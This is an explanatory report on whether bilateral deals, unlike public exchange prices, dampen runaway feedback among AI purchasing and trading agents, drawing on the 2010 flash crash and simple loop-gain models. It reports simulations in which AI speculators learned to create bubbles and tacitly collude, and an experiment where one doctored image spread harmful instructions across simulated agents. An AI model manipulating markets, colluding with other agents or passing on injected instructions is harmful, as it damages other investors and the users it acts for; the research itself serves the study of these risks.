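# Whether the lack of a shared public price dampens feedback among AI agents

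## Public prices, bilateral deals and AI agents that trade for organisations

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person or organisation with little supervision, usually using a large language model to choose each step. Such agents now shop, pay for data and haggle with suppliers. Stock exchanges have had automated traders for much longer, and some accidents have involved them. In the flash crash of May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Automated traders sold as prices fell, and all of them could see the falling prices.

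Most AI agents that buy for companies and households deal with one seller at a time rather than trading on an exchange, so no single price reflects what they are all doing. Some people expect this to make runaway feedback less likely, because agents can't react to purchases they can't see. That may be right, but many agents might still make the same mistake on the same day for reasons other than reacting to one another.

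### One purchase, two ways of buying

Suppose a company's purchasing agent needs 250 terabytes of cloud storage for the coming month. Suppose first that storage trades on an exchange, as wheat and shares do. The exchange keeps an order book, a live list of offers to buy and sell that all its traders can see. The last trade was at $20 a terabyte, and the cheapest offers to sell are 100 terabytes at $20, 200 at $21 and 300 at $23. The agent buys all 100 terabytes at $20 and another 150 at $21, for a total of $5,150.

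Every other trader's screen updates at once to show the last trade at $21 and only 50 terabytes left at that price. A second agent that wants 100 terabytes must now pay $2,200, up from $2,000 a few minutes earlier. It doesn't need to know who bought the rest or why. The price of the last trade on an exchange is a public price, meaning one that every participant can see at the same moment.

Suppose the same agent now buys by negotiation. It gets quotes of $21.50, $22 and $24 from three providers. It offers the cheapest provider a one-year contract in return for a lower price, and they settle on $19.50 with a cap on the fee for moving data out. This is a bilateral deal, a transaction that two parties agree between themselves on terms that others do not automatically see. The other two providers learn only that they did not win the contract. A rival company's agent may pay the same provider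 $23 that afternoon and never learn of the lower price.

*From Chats to Markets* (2026) models negotiation between AI agents and divides information in much the same way. The product description is public, while each buyer's and seller's preferences are private. Two agents exchange messages until they both accept the same contract, run out of rounds, or reach terms that would leave one of them worse off than no deal.

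The word "automatically" in the definition matters, because some negotiated deals are easy to observe. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic set up a small marketplace in which copies of its model Claude bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees, with no human approving the deals. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) records 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Two agents haggled over each sale in a shared channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and several agents bid up the price of a lab-grown ruby from $60 to $65. Even there, prices did not settle at a going rate. In separate runs of the market, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 and for $38. The difference was the seller's agent, which ran on a stronger model when it got the higher price.

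### What agents buy, sell and negotiate in late 2026

Consumer agents reached a wider public in the autumn of 2026. In September OpenAI launched Dots, assistants inside ChatGPT that can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. On 2 December it opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Meta's Muse and an assistant from the startup Instinct compete with them. In mid-October Google launched a shopping cart inside its search engine and its Gemini app that holds goods from several retailers and takes the payment, according to Constantin's *Google launches Universal Cart in the US* (2026). In nearly all of this shopping, the retailer has already set the price. Retailers also decide for themselves whether and how to let agents in, as PYMNTS reported in *Walmart and Home Depot Set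 the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026).

Negotiation is more common in purchasing by companies. Walmart uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate with thousands of suppliers over "tail spend", the many small contracts that make up the last part of a company's purchasing budget. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) gives this example, citing Pactum's own website, and adds that Arkestro, Globality and Fairmarkit manage procurement negotiations for Boeing, BP and other large buyers. In that paper's experiments, language-model agents with private information reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the greatest possible joint gain, not counting losses from delay. They took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25. According to *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), human brokers, software agents or both also negotiate in freight, ride-hailing,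 labour and housing markets.

Agents also let a buyer in a market of private deals find out more about prices. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic analysis of markets with AI agents, that an agent can request and compare many quotes in parallel at far lower cost than a human. An agent with fifty recent quotes for storage knows roughly what storage costs. But its estimate is private, and another company's agent, with different quotes an hour later, may reach a different one.

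Payment systems for agents have multiplied since 2025. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, released in September 2025, relies on signed digital records called mandates. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that now hosts the protocol, explains that a checkout mandate records what the user wants to buy, and a payment mandate records how the user wants to pay, including the budget. Both mandates are open at first, meaning they set limits on what the agent may do, and are closed when the agent settles on a particular purchase. A companion standard, Verifiable Intent, can show the merchant and the card issuer different parts of the record to protect the customer's privacy. Neither standard shows the terms of a purchase to other buyers.

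In January 2026 Google released the Universal Commerce Protocol, an open standard that lets an agent find a merchant's products, fill a cart, pay and follow the order. In early September Rijo (2026) reported in *Explaining UCP* that just 26 sites had adopted it. Six weeks later Google launched its shopping cart, which uses the protocol for checkout and includes Nike, Target, Walmart and Shopify sellers among its merchants. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol lets one agent find another that can do a job, hand over the task and follow its progress, as LaMontagne explains in *AI Agents Want to Shop for You*. In June 2026 Mastercard introduced a network through which agents can pay one another small sums.

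These protocols specify how an agent can reach a seller, show what its user has authorised and pay. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) examines three other standards, which cover reaching a resource, paying for it and checking an agent's identity and past behaviour. It lists as unanswered the further question of who gets a resource when many agents want the same one. Stock exchanges decide this with an order book or an auction, which also produces a public price, but agent commerce has no general equivalent.

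It is hard to establish how much money moves through agent payments, and the headline counts mislead. The best-measured system is x402, a protocol from the crypto exchange Coinbase that lets a program pay for a web resource when it requests it. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments on the blockchain Base in the 280 days to 23 June 2026, worth $44.1 million in total, or about 32 cents each. About 85% of the payments were circular or ran between wallets in a single linked cluster. The researchers could trace only $187,861 to a service they could name, and at most $20.3 million was not provably manufactured. Agent payments were still a fraction of commerce in June, according to *Mastercard launches protocol to let AI agents pay each other, send micropayments* (Weiss, 2026), and American Banker's *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic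 AI standards group* also found that agents were not yet widely making purchases. Because the record of real agent markets is short, much of the evidence about their stability has to come from experiments and from older markets in which people or simpler programs deal in pairs.

### Where a common price is visible

Agents meet several kinds of price, which differ in who can see them and in what makes them move.

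| Setting | Who can see the price | What moves it |
|---|---|---|
| Shares or commodities on an exchange | Every trader, at the same moment | Trades and new offers |
| Goods in an online shop | Anyone who looks | The retailer's decision |
| Data sold per request | Anyone who asks the seller | The seller's decision |
| Negotiated supply contracts | The two parties | Bargaining between them |

A shop price is as visible as a share price, but it responds to buyers more slowly. A thousand agents can buy the same kettle, and the listed price stays the same until the retailer changes it. If the retailer's software raises prices whenever demand picks up, the shop works more like an exchange.

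Data sold per request is a less obvious case. The *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), which tests whether agents spend a client's money well, has them buy financial data through x402 at prices the seller quotes. Each payment goes onto a public blockchain, where anyone can look it up. But Ling and colleagues note that most of these records are plain transfers of money, with no price, order book or spread (the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell). An observer can see the payment to a seller but cannot read a market price from it.

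### Reacting to one another, or to the same thing

Agents are synchronised when many of them act the same way at about the same time. The term describes only this pattern, which can arise in two different ways.

Agents can act alike because of reflexive feedback or a common cause. In reflexive feedback, agents' actions change a signal, and the changed signal prompts more of the same actions. A common cause is an outside input that makes agents act alike even though none of them is reacting to the others, such as a news headline or an AI model that many of them share.

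One way to separate them is to ask whether the agents would still move together if each were cut off from all traces of the others' actions. Those traces have to include more than public prices, because an agent can also learn what others have done from a queue, an empty shelf, a rumour, or a higher quote from a supplier who has just sold most of its stock.

Suppose fifty people on a street open umbrellas within the same half-minute. If each were on a separate street, unable to see or hear the others, and the same rain fell, they would still open their umbrellas at about the same time, so the rain is a common cause.

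A bank run, by contrast, is driven by reflexive feedback. A bank lends out most of what its depositors put in and can repay only some of them at short notice. A depositor who sees a queue outside has good reason to join it before the cash runs out, and joining makes the queue longer. If the queue and all news of it were hidden, most depositors would leave their money in the bank.

Feedback is seldom the only cause of a real run. If the queue began because a newspaper reported heavy losses at the bank, some readers would withdraw their money even in isolation. The thought experiment then separates the withdrawals that would happen anyway, which come from the common cause, from the additional ones, which come from feedback. A bank can also fail without any feedback. If enough depositors read the report and each moves their money by phone, unaware of the others, the bank runs out of cash.

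Accounts of what could go wrong with AI agents often leave this distinction unclear. The law firm Linklaters gives the example of one agent that misreads a promotional message and triggers other agents to place large orders, expecting discounts that do not exist. Cutting the other agents off from the first would stop the orders if they had picked up its error, but not if they had all misread the same badly worded message in the same way.

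A public price can expose many agents to a common cause or form part of a feedback loop among them. Google's shopping cart sends alerts when the price of a saved item drops. If a retailer cuts a price to clear its warehouse, a thousand agents may receive the alert and buy within minutes, even if none of them knows about the other buyers. They are all responding to the retailer's cut. The price becomes part of a feedback loop only when the agents' own purchases move it and that movement triggers more purchases.

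A common cause and reflexive feedback can both lead agents to buy storage. Suppose a fire destroys a large data centre. Agents instructed to keep their companies supplied read the news and buy at once, so the fire is the common cause of their purchases. On an exchange, those purchases push the price from $20 to $23. Reflexive feedback follows when the rise prompts other agents, instructed to buy before storage gets more expensive, to buy as well. If all these agents negotiate privately with providers instead, they can still read about the fire, but they no longer all see the price jump to $23.

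Does removing the public price weaken feedback among agents? If so, does it also prevent synchronised failure, in which many agents make the same damaging move at about the same time?

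## How a shared price turns selling into more selling

Whether removing a public price weakens feedback depends on how much of the feedback occurs through the price. The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is a good case because researchers have had records of every trade in the market where it began.

That market trades the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. An investor who owns shares can sell E-mini contracts to protect against a fall. Each contract was worth about $55,000 at the time, and all trading took place on one electronic exchange in Chicago. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) explains that the exchange published its trades and the part of its order book closest to the current price in real time but kept the traders' names secret.

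### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Staff at two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the afternoon's events in a joint report. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited version of the report's summary.

Investors were already nervous about the European debt crisis. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%, and standing offers to buy E-mini contracts had shrunk from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion. Traders call the amount on offer near the current price the market's depth. The less depth there is, the further a given sale pushes the price down.

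At 2:32 a mutual fund company, which the media identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program set to sell 9% of the number of contracts that the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, while the company's earlier sale of the same number of contracts, done partly by hand and partly with programs that considered price and time, had taken more than five hours.

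Many of the early buyers were high-frequency traders, firms that use computers to trade very often and rarely hold much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they usually hold, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them. The combined selling pushed the price down by about 3% in four minutes. Arbitrageurs, who profit from gaps between the prices of nearly identical assets, bought the cheaper futures and sold the matching shares. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell by about 3% in the same four minutes.

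With few other buyers, the high-frequency traders passed contracts among themselves. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price dropped another 1.7% in those 15 seconds. Offers to buy fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned during the pause, and the price steadied and then rose, even though the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its price before the plunge.

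Individual shares had a separate crisis from about 2:45. Many firms that normally offer to buy and sell had set their systems to pause after a sharp price move. During the pause, staff had to work out whether the prices were real and whether there had been a disaster they hadn't yet heard about. Some firms came back with worse prices, and a significant number left the market altogether.

Meanwhile, falling prices triggered stop-loss orders, standing instructions to sell if a share drops to a chosen level. With so few buyers left, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. But over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their 2:40 price.

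### What the traders were reacting to

The public price carried several of these reactions, but not all of them.

| Who or what acted | Signal | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The fund's selling program | Total trading volume | Sold faster as trading picked up |
| High-frequency traders | Their own holdings | Resold what they had just bought |
| Arbitrageurs | The gap between two public prices | Spread the fall from futures to shares |
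| Automatic pauses at trading firms | Sharp moves in public prices | Took buyers out of the market |
| Stop-loss orders | A public price reaching a set level | Added sellers |

The program that started the sale did not take price into account. In *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), Marron reads the regulators' findings as a feedback loop through trading volume, in which the first sales raised volume and the program responded by selling faster. Everyone on an exchange can also see volume, so a market without a public price could still have this kind of loop if it published its trading volume.

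The high-frequency traders had private limits on their holdings, which would have given them a reason to resell even if they could not see what other traders were doing. But their sales affected everyone else through the price, which triggered the pauses and the stop-loss orders.

### Where accounts of the cause differ

The regulators said the fund's program played a leading role. Themis Trading, a brokerage, blamed the high-frequency traders rather than the order itself, because they passed contracts back and forth and so inflated the volume that the program was following.

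The program's selling could sustain itself only if the contracts it sold were resold repeatedly. If each contract had changed hands only once, it would have added one contract to the volume and so 0.09 of a contract to the program's next round of selling. To sustain the selling, each contract would have had to generate about eleven trades within the minute, because 9% of eleven is roughly one.

The published figures leave some doubt about how closely the program followed its rule. The regulators reported that high-frequency traders traded nearly 140,000 contracts between 2:41 and 2:44, or just over 33% of the total. Themis Trading infers that about 424,000 contracts traded in those four minutes. At its 9% target, the program would have sold about 38,000 of them, more than the 35,000 it sold in the 13 minutes from 2:32 to 2:45. Either the program fell behind its target or the inferred total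 is too high, as it would be if the regulators had counted purchases and sales separately.

Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether high-frequency traders behaved unusually during the crash. They had transaction records for more than 15,000 accounts and classed 16 as high-frequency traders based on their behaviour over the previous three days. They then examined, second by second, how these accounts' holdings moved with the price. This pattern did not change significantly while prices were falling, though it did for slower market makers, who also buy and sell throughout the day but much less often.

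This is evidence that the fastest traders didn't panic, but their normal behaviour may still have done harm that afternoon. On the three ordinary days, they made about 34% of aggressive sales (those that accept a standing offer to buy rather than wait for a buyer), but about 55% of those just before the price ticked down. The same habit may do little damage in a deep market but a lot in a shallow one. The study draws no conclusion about cause, since holdings and prices affect each other.

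Its other main finding is that high-frequency traders and market makers could absorb little of the selling. Together they never held more than 6,000 contracts, a small fraction of the 75,000 that the fund wanted to sell. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were reducing their positions for the day sold over 80,000 contracts net, while those building positions bought only about 50,000. The price had to fall far enough to attract buyers for the remaining 30,000.

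The fund accounted for less than half of those 80,000 contracts. The other sellers may have been reacting to the falling price, or they may all have been reacting to the news from Europe that had unsettled markets all day. The trading records show who sold and when, but not why. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was no single culprit and attributed much of the day's nervousness to Europe.

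Sources also disagree about how forcefully the fund sold. The data firm Nanex argued that the fund's program never placed orders designed to trade immediately. Kirilenko and colleagues cite later work by Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who found that about half of the fund's sell orders were set to accept whatever price was available.

In 2015 another suspect emerged when US prosecutors accused the London trader Navinder Singh Sarao of spoofing, which means placing large orders and cancelling them before they trade to mislead others about supply and demand. The CFTC held Sarao significantly responsible for the imbalance of orders that day. Spoofing depends on a public order book, because a fake order can influence only the traders who see it.

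### The size of the loop

A simple formula shows when selling that spreads through a public price dies out. The numbers used here are invented for illustration and don't model 6 May.

Suppose N agents watch the same share price. Whenever the price falls by 1%, each agent sells b shares, and each share sold lowers the price by c%. A fall of 1% therefore leads to bN sales, which lower the price by a further bcN%. This quantity is the loop gain, the size of the next round of reactions divided by the size of the last:

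G = bcN

The second fall prompts a third, which is G times as large again. An initial fall of 1% grows to

1 + G + G² + G³ + … = 1/(1 − G) per cent,

as long as G is below 1.

Suppose each agent sells 2 shares for every 1% fall in the price, and each share sold lowers the price by 0.0004%. With 1,000 agents, a 1% fall leads them to sell 2,000 shares, which lowers the price by another 0.8%. The next two rounds lower it by 0.64% and 0.51%, and the total fall, including the first 1%, approaches 5%.

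| Agents | Loop gain | Total fall after an initial 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.2 | 1.25% |
| 500 | 0.4 | 1.67% |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 5% |
| 1,200 | 0.96 | 25% |
| 1,250 | 1 | No limit |

Doubling the number of agents from 250 to 500 makes little difference, but going from 1,000 to 1,200 makes the price fall five times as large. At 1,250 agents, each round of selling is as big as the one before, so the total fall grows without limit. A real price would eventually stop falling, because the agents would run out of shares, bargain hunters would step in or the exchange would halt trading.

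N appears in the formula because every agent sees every fall, whoever caused it. More traders don't always make a market less stable, though. The table holds c fixed, which assumes that added traders sell when the price falls but add no depth to the market. If depth grows in proportion to the number of traders, each sale moves the price less. With 10,000 agents and ten times the depth, c drops to 0.00004 and the loop gain is still 2 × 0.00004 × 10,000 = 0.8. In general, if c = k/N, then G = bk, which doesn't depend on N.

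Buyers can also withdraw their offers while the number of traders stays the same, and the loss of depth can be as dangerous as additional sellers. Offers to buy the E-mini fell from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion before the big sale began. If the effect of each sale is inversely proportional to depth, that decline multiplies c by about 2.3. A loop gain of 0.4 would rise to about 0.9, and the total fall after an initial 1% drop would grow from under 2% to about 10%.

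The formula also separates feedback from whatever started the fall. In the case with 1,000 agents, an outside event causes an initial 1% fall and feedback causes a further 4%. Feedback's share of the total is therefore four fifths, which equals the loop gain of 0.8. If a headline makes many agents sell at once, their selling is part of the initial fall and would happen even with a loop gain of zero.

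### Measuring feedback in real markets

Nobody can observe b and c for every trader, so researchers have tried to estimate feedback from the timing of price moves. They borrow a model from the study of earthquakes, in which each tremor makes aftershocks more likely for a while. The model, called a Hawkes process, gives the rate of price moves at time t as

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ).

Here μ is the rate at which outside events move the price. Each earlier move, at time tᵢ, adds a contribution φ that fades over time. The sum of φ over all later times is the branching ratio n, which is the average number of further moves that one move directly triggers. When n is below 1, it is also the share of all moves that earlier moves triggered, for the same reason that the loop gain of 0.8 was the share of the fall due to feedback.

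Vladimir Filimonov and Didier Sornette applied this model to the E-mini in *Quantifying Reflexivity in Financial Markets* (2012). They estimated that outside information caused about 70% of price changes in 1998 but less than 30% from 2007 on. The branching ratio therefore rose from about 0.3 to more than 0.7 as trading became automated. They interpreted this as the market moving closer to the critical value of 1, at which activity can sustain itself without news.

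Stephen Hardiman, Nicolas Bercot and Jean-Philippe Bouchaud disagreed in *Critical Reflexivity in Financial Markets* (2013). They also studied the E-mini, but allowed for reactions that fade over hours or days rather than minutes. They estimated that the branching ratio stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011, while reactions became faster. A method that looks only at short intervals misses slow reactions, so its estimate of feedback rises when the same reactions happen faster. If Hardiman and colleagues are right, the apparent rise in feedback isn't evidence that the market had become less stable. Filimonov and Sornette replied that estimates near 1 can also be an artifact of the method, for example when the rate of outside events changes during the period.

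That reply points to a wider problem, which is that the model uses only the timing of price moves to identify which ones triggered others. If news arrives in bursts, price moves will cluster even if traders aren't reacting to each other, and the model may count some of those moves as feedback. The branching ratio also counts moves in both directions, so a rise that follows a fall increases it just as a second fall would. A ratio near 1 can therefore occur in an orderly market, and it can't replace G for predicting the size of a crash.

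### AI speculators that exploit price-chasers

The agents in the formula respond mechanically to price falls. More capable agents could learn to profit from agents that do. Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein of the Wharton School, with Yan Ji of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, have simulated this possibility.

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market that includes positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. The market also has arbitrageurs, who bet against mispricing but only up to a limit, and a few speculators, who have information about the asset's true value. The speculators are AI programs that learn to trade by trial and error.

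In *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), each trading program keeps a table of the estimated profit from every action in every market situation, and updates it after each trade. The program usually picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another. A basic version only reacts to past results, but the version in this study can also plan by accounting for how a trade now will change the situation it faces later.

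The planning programs learned to create bubbles. When the asset's true value rose, they bought heavily at the same time and pushed the price above that value. The rise drew in the price-chasing investors, who pushed the price higher. The programs then sold at the inflated price, and it fell back. Goldstein (2026), in slides on the same research, calls this last stage a crash-like reversal. The strategy also works in the other direction, with the programs first driving the price too low.

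Surprisingly, the programs coordinated without communicating. Once a bubble is large, each speculator has a reason to sell before the others. When there is no large bubble, the others can do little to punish a speculator who departs from the shared pattern. According to Dou, the programs overcame both problems with rules based on the price. In the simpler rules of this kind that Goldstein describes, an unexpected price move indicates that someone has departed from the pattern, and the others respond by trading aggressively, which reduces everyone's profits. The public price in the simulation therefore both attracted the price-chasers and let the speculators monitor one another.

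An earlier study by the same team suggests what happens when random trading makes the price harder to interpret. The basic programs learned to hold back from competing with each other and so earned more. When there was little random trading, they enforced this restraint through the price. With a moderate amount, the collusion disappeared. With a lot, the programs held back again, this time because a few bad outcomes had taught them to avoid aggressive trading. This looks more like a common cause than feedback, because programs that learned in the same way had picked up the same bias. Obscuring the price therefore stopped the programs from coordinating through it, but did not stop them from behaving alike because of a shared bias.

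So far the evidence comes only from simulations, and Goldstein describes both studies as work in progress. Researchers cannot yet check for the same behaviour in real trading data because they don't know which traders use which algorithms. The simulated programs also learn from tables of payoffs and are much simpler than the language-model agents that now shop and negotiate.

Goldstein argues that it is safer to generalise from experiments on algorithms than from experiments on people, because an algorithm does not know whether it is in a laboratory. That argument applies only to the speculators, because the researchers chose how strongly the other investors chase prices and how much the arbitrageurs can do to stop them. The destabilising strategies emerged when price-chasing was strong. Real investors who kept losing money by chasing prices might stop, and arbitrageurs with more capital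 could bet against a bubble before it grew large.

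## The argument that separate deals tie agents together more loosely

In the flash crash and the simulated bubbles, traders reacted to one another through a shared price. In its strongest form, the argument for expecting fewer such runaways among agents that deal in pairs has four steps:

1. A reaction can run away quickly only if some signal carries each agent's action to everyone else.
2. Bilateral deals produce no such signal, because only the two parties see the terms.
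3. One agent's action therefore reaches only the few agents it deals with next, and it reaches them later.
4. Nothing else that agents share carries their actions to one another as a price does.

If all four are true, feedback is weaker among agents that deal in pairs than among traders on an exchange. Negotiation may weaken it further, since a buyer that gets an absurd quote can go to another supplier.

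The conclusion covers only feedback, so a common cause could still make the agents act alike.

### What researchers have argued

The whole argument is hard to find in print. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It proposes giving groups of agents their own specialised currencies, partly to isolate risks, so that a failure in one group is less likely to spread across the wider network.

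But people would have to build these barriers deliberately. Without them, Tomašev and colleagues expect an agent economy to emerge by accident, so closely tied to the human economy that a flash crash could spread into it. They also expect bargaining to accelerate into "high-frequency negotiation" as each user's agent seeks the best terms. Their main concern about such bargaining is inequality, because more capable agents tend to get better deals.

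The mathematical model in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, by Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee (2026), gives a reason to value barriers between agents. In the model, a fault starts in one agent and spreads along links to others. If the agents are split into ten equal groups with no links between them, the fault can reach at most a tenth of the agents. Dealing in pairs doesn't isolate groups in this way, because a supplier with customers in two groups links them.

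Most writing on the risks of interacting agents tends to count against this argument. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025), networks of AI agents may be larger than human ones because software is easy to copy, faster because agents act quickly, and denser because a general-purpose agent can deal with many kinds of counterpart. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) argues that AI agents would probably have more flexible ways than trading algorithms to exploit an unstable market or deliberately destabilise one.

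Others apply the example of the 2010 flash crash to AI agents in general. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, uses it as a precedent for accidental harm from interacting AI agents. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025) describes a similar hypothetical cascade outside finance, in which each agent does its job properly. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) similarly describes the 2010 crash as a shock that no participant caused alone and that all amplified by responding correctly to their inputs.

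These warnings show that well-behaved agents can do damage together. But the flash crash happened on exchanges, where traders share a public price. Applying its lesson to agents that deal in pairs assumes that the public price was not essential to the crash.

### Herding needs some way to coordinate

Older research on investors gives some support to the claim that runaways need a widely seen signal. In *Rational herding in financial economics*, Devenow and Welch (1996) reviewed models in which sensible investors imitate one another. They write that herding requires a coordination mechanism, and they set aside cases where investors buy the same shares only because they all received the same information, which this report calls a common cause.

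However, besides price movements, they also allow for people watching each other directly, as depositors do when they see a queue outside a bank. They also cite research by Raghuram Rajan on banks in New England, which for many quarters put off setting aside more money for bad loans despite mounting losses. Once one bank set more aside, almost all the others immediately followed. Those banks were responding to another bank's announcement rather than to a market price, so hiding prices would not have stopped them.

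### A loop made of deals

A simple model shows how a shock could travel through bilateral deals. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose an agent accepts bad terms that cost its company $1,000. It tries to recover some of the money by bargaining harder in its next k deals, and each of those counterparties loses a fraction s of the original amount. Each counterparty then does the same in its own next k deals. The loop gain is

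G = ks.

With k = 4 and s = 0.1, four counterparties lose $100 each, or $400 in all. They pass on $10 to each of 16 others, or $160 in all, and the losses keep shrinking with each round. The worsened terms across all deals add up to $1,000/(1 − 0.4), or about $1,667. This total measures disruption rather than lost wealth, because one party to each deal gains what the other gives up.

| Onward deals (k) | Strength of each reaction (s) | Loop gain | Total effect of a $1,000 shock |
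|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | $1,667 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | $5,000 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | $5,000 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 1 | No limit |

The formula for separate deals doesn't include the size of the population. If a market grows from a thousand agents to a million and each still makes four onward deals at the same strength, the gain stays at 0.4. With a public price, every watcher reacts to the same fall, so the gain, bcN, rises with the number of watchers.

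That advantage disappears if the exchange gets deeper as it grows, because each sale then moves the price less. Nagaraj and Lee find something similar in a model where every agent responds to the average behaviour of the others. If each agent's behaviour shifts by a fraction λ of any change in that average, a shock is multiplied by 1/(1 − λ), however many agents there are. With λ = 0.5, the shock doubles. A common signal is therefore more dangerous than separate deals only if agents respond to it more strongly in total, or if the market does not deepen as it grows.

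Separate deals keep the gain low only while agents have few onward deals or react weakly. A human buyer might sign four supply contracts in a month, but software can negotiate hundreds at once. One natural limit is that an agent trying only to get its money back stops once it has recovered the full $1,000, so the gain can't go above 1 no matter how many deals the agent makes.

A cruder rule removes that limit. Suppose an agent loses $1,000 and then charges every later customer an extra $50, so s is 0.05. It recovers its loss after 20 customers. If it continues until it has charged 100 customers, it collects an extra $5,000, and the gain is 5.

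The formula also leaves out time. If each round of deals takes a day, people have several days to notice that terms are getting worse, but if a round takes a minute, the same sequence may be over before anyone looks.

Nagaraj and Lee's model of a spreading fault has the same mathematical form. Its branching ratio, β, is the average number of links per agent multiplied by the chance that a link passes the fault on. When β is below 1, outbreaks stay small. Above 1, an outbreak that takes hold reaches a share S of all agents, where

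S = 1 − e^(−βS).

In one of the paper's examples, faults spread through technical connections with a ratio of 0.8 and through persuasive messages between agents with a ratio of 0.4. The outbreak would die out if it had only one of these routes. Together the ratios add up to 1.2, and solving the equation shows that the outbreak would affect about 31% of the agents. Measuring the gain from deals alone could therefore give false reassurance if agents also influence one another in other ways. However, the model describes compromised agents rather than prices, so it doesn't show how large k and s are in real commerce.

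### A hard case for each step

**Two participants can be enough for a runaway, though the argument assumes it needs a signal that reaches everyone.** Hammond and colleagues recount that in 2011 two simple pricing bots on Amazon kept adjusting the price of a biology textbook in response to each other until both listed it at $24 million. Anyone could see the prices, but the loop needed only the two bots. If one bot always charged 1% less than its rival and the other 30% more, each full round would multiply the price by 0.99 × 1.3, or about 1.29. Starting from $50, the price would pass $24 million in 52 rounds.

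The episode did no harm, and other sellers had no reason to follow. It suggests the narrower claim that runaway feedback needs a widely seen signal to spread across a whole market, though two companies' agents could still run up a large loss between themselves.

A single bilateral deal produces no common signal, but agents have good reason to pool what they know. Tomašev and colleagues imagine a robot's agent that is offered payment for a task. It pays an online agent, which has gathered information from many others, to help it judge whether the price is fair. If thousands of agents consulted the same adviser, and their deals fed into its next estimate, that estimate could act much like a public price.

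Dealing without any common guide may also be difficult. The economist Alex Imas describes an experiment in which AI agents had to coordinate exchanges among themselves. Two agents managed it, but with 8 to 12 agents, fewer than half the transactions succeeded. The number of possible pairs grows quickly, from one with two agents to 66 with 12 and 499,500 with 1,000. If real markets have the same trouble, companies may turn to brokers or central marketplaces, and their agents' deals would then no longer be separate.

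Even when deals are separate, one agent's action can reach many others quickly, contrary to the premise that it reaches few others, and later. Suppose a storage provider's agent raises its price by 5% and sends the new quote to 500 buyers within a minute. Each negotiation is private, yet all 500 buyers react at about the same time. At first they are reacting to a common cause, as shoppers do when a retailer cuts its prices, rather than to each other.

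The price rise turns into feedback if the buyers order early to avoid further increases and the supplier's agent raises its price again because orders are up. If each of 500 buyers orders 2 extra terabytes for every 1% rise, and each extra terabyte adds 0.0008% to the next quote, the gain is 2 × 0.0008 × 500 = 0.8. This is the same formula as for a public price, with the supplier's customers in place of the traders on an exchange.

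Contact between agents can also spread harm quickly without a hub. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues in which a single doctored image spread harmful instructions through the routine interactions of up to a million simulated agents. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubles at each step, 20 steps are enough to reach a million. Unlike a copied image, which keeps its full effect, a bad deal usually has less effect each time an agent passes on part of the cost.

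A shared supply might link agents even when they have no shared price. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives the example of energy-trading agents that draw on the same reservoir. Each agent's use makes sense for its own task, but together they can drain it. The report cites work by Leibo and colleagues suggesting that agents that see others taking too much may take more themselves. In that case, the agents respond to each other through the falling water level rather than through a price.

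The report also describes simulations of shared fisheries and pastures in which language-model agents with neutral instructions usually depleted the resource quickly. That isn't clear evidence of feedback, because the agents might have taken too much even if they couldn't see what the others were doing.

Agents may also read the same news, run on the same base model (a general AI model that many agents are built on) or deal through the same platform. News and base models are mainly common causes, which the argument does not cover. Hammond and colleagues warn that agents following a common signal with similar strategies can destabilise a market by trading at the same time, and that this could get much worse if a handful of models make the decisions.

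### What evidence each step needs

To test whether a market-wide runaway needs a widely seen signal, researchers would have to run the same agents with the same goals, both with and without a public price. They would also have to vary what else the agents can observe, since an announcement alone was enough for the New England banks.

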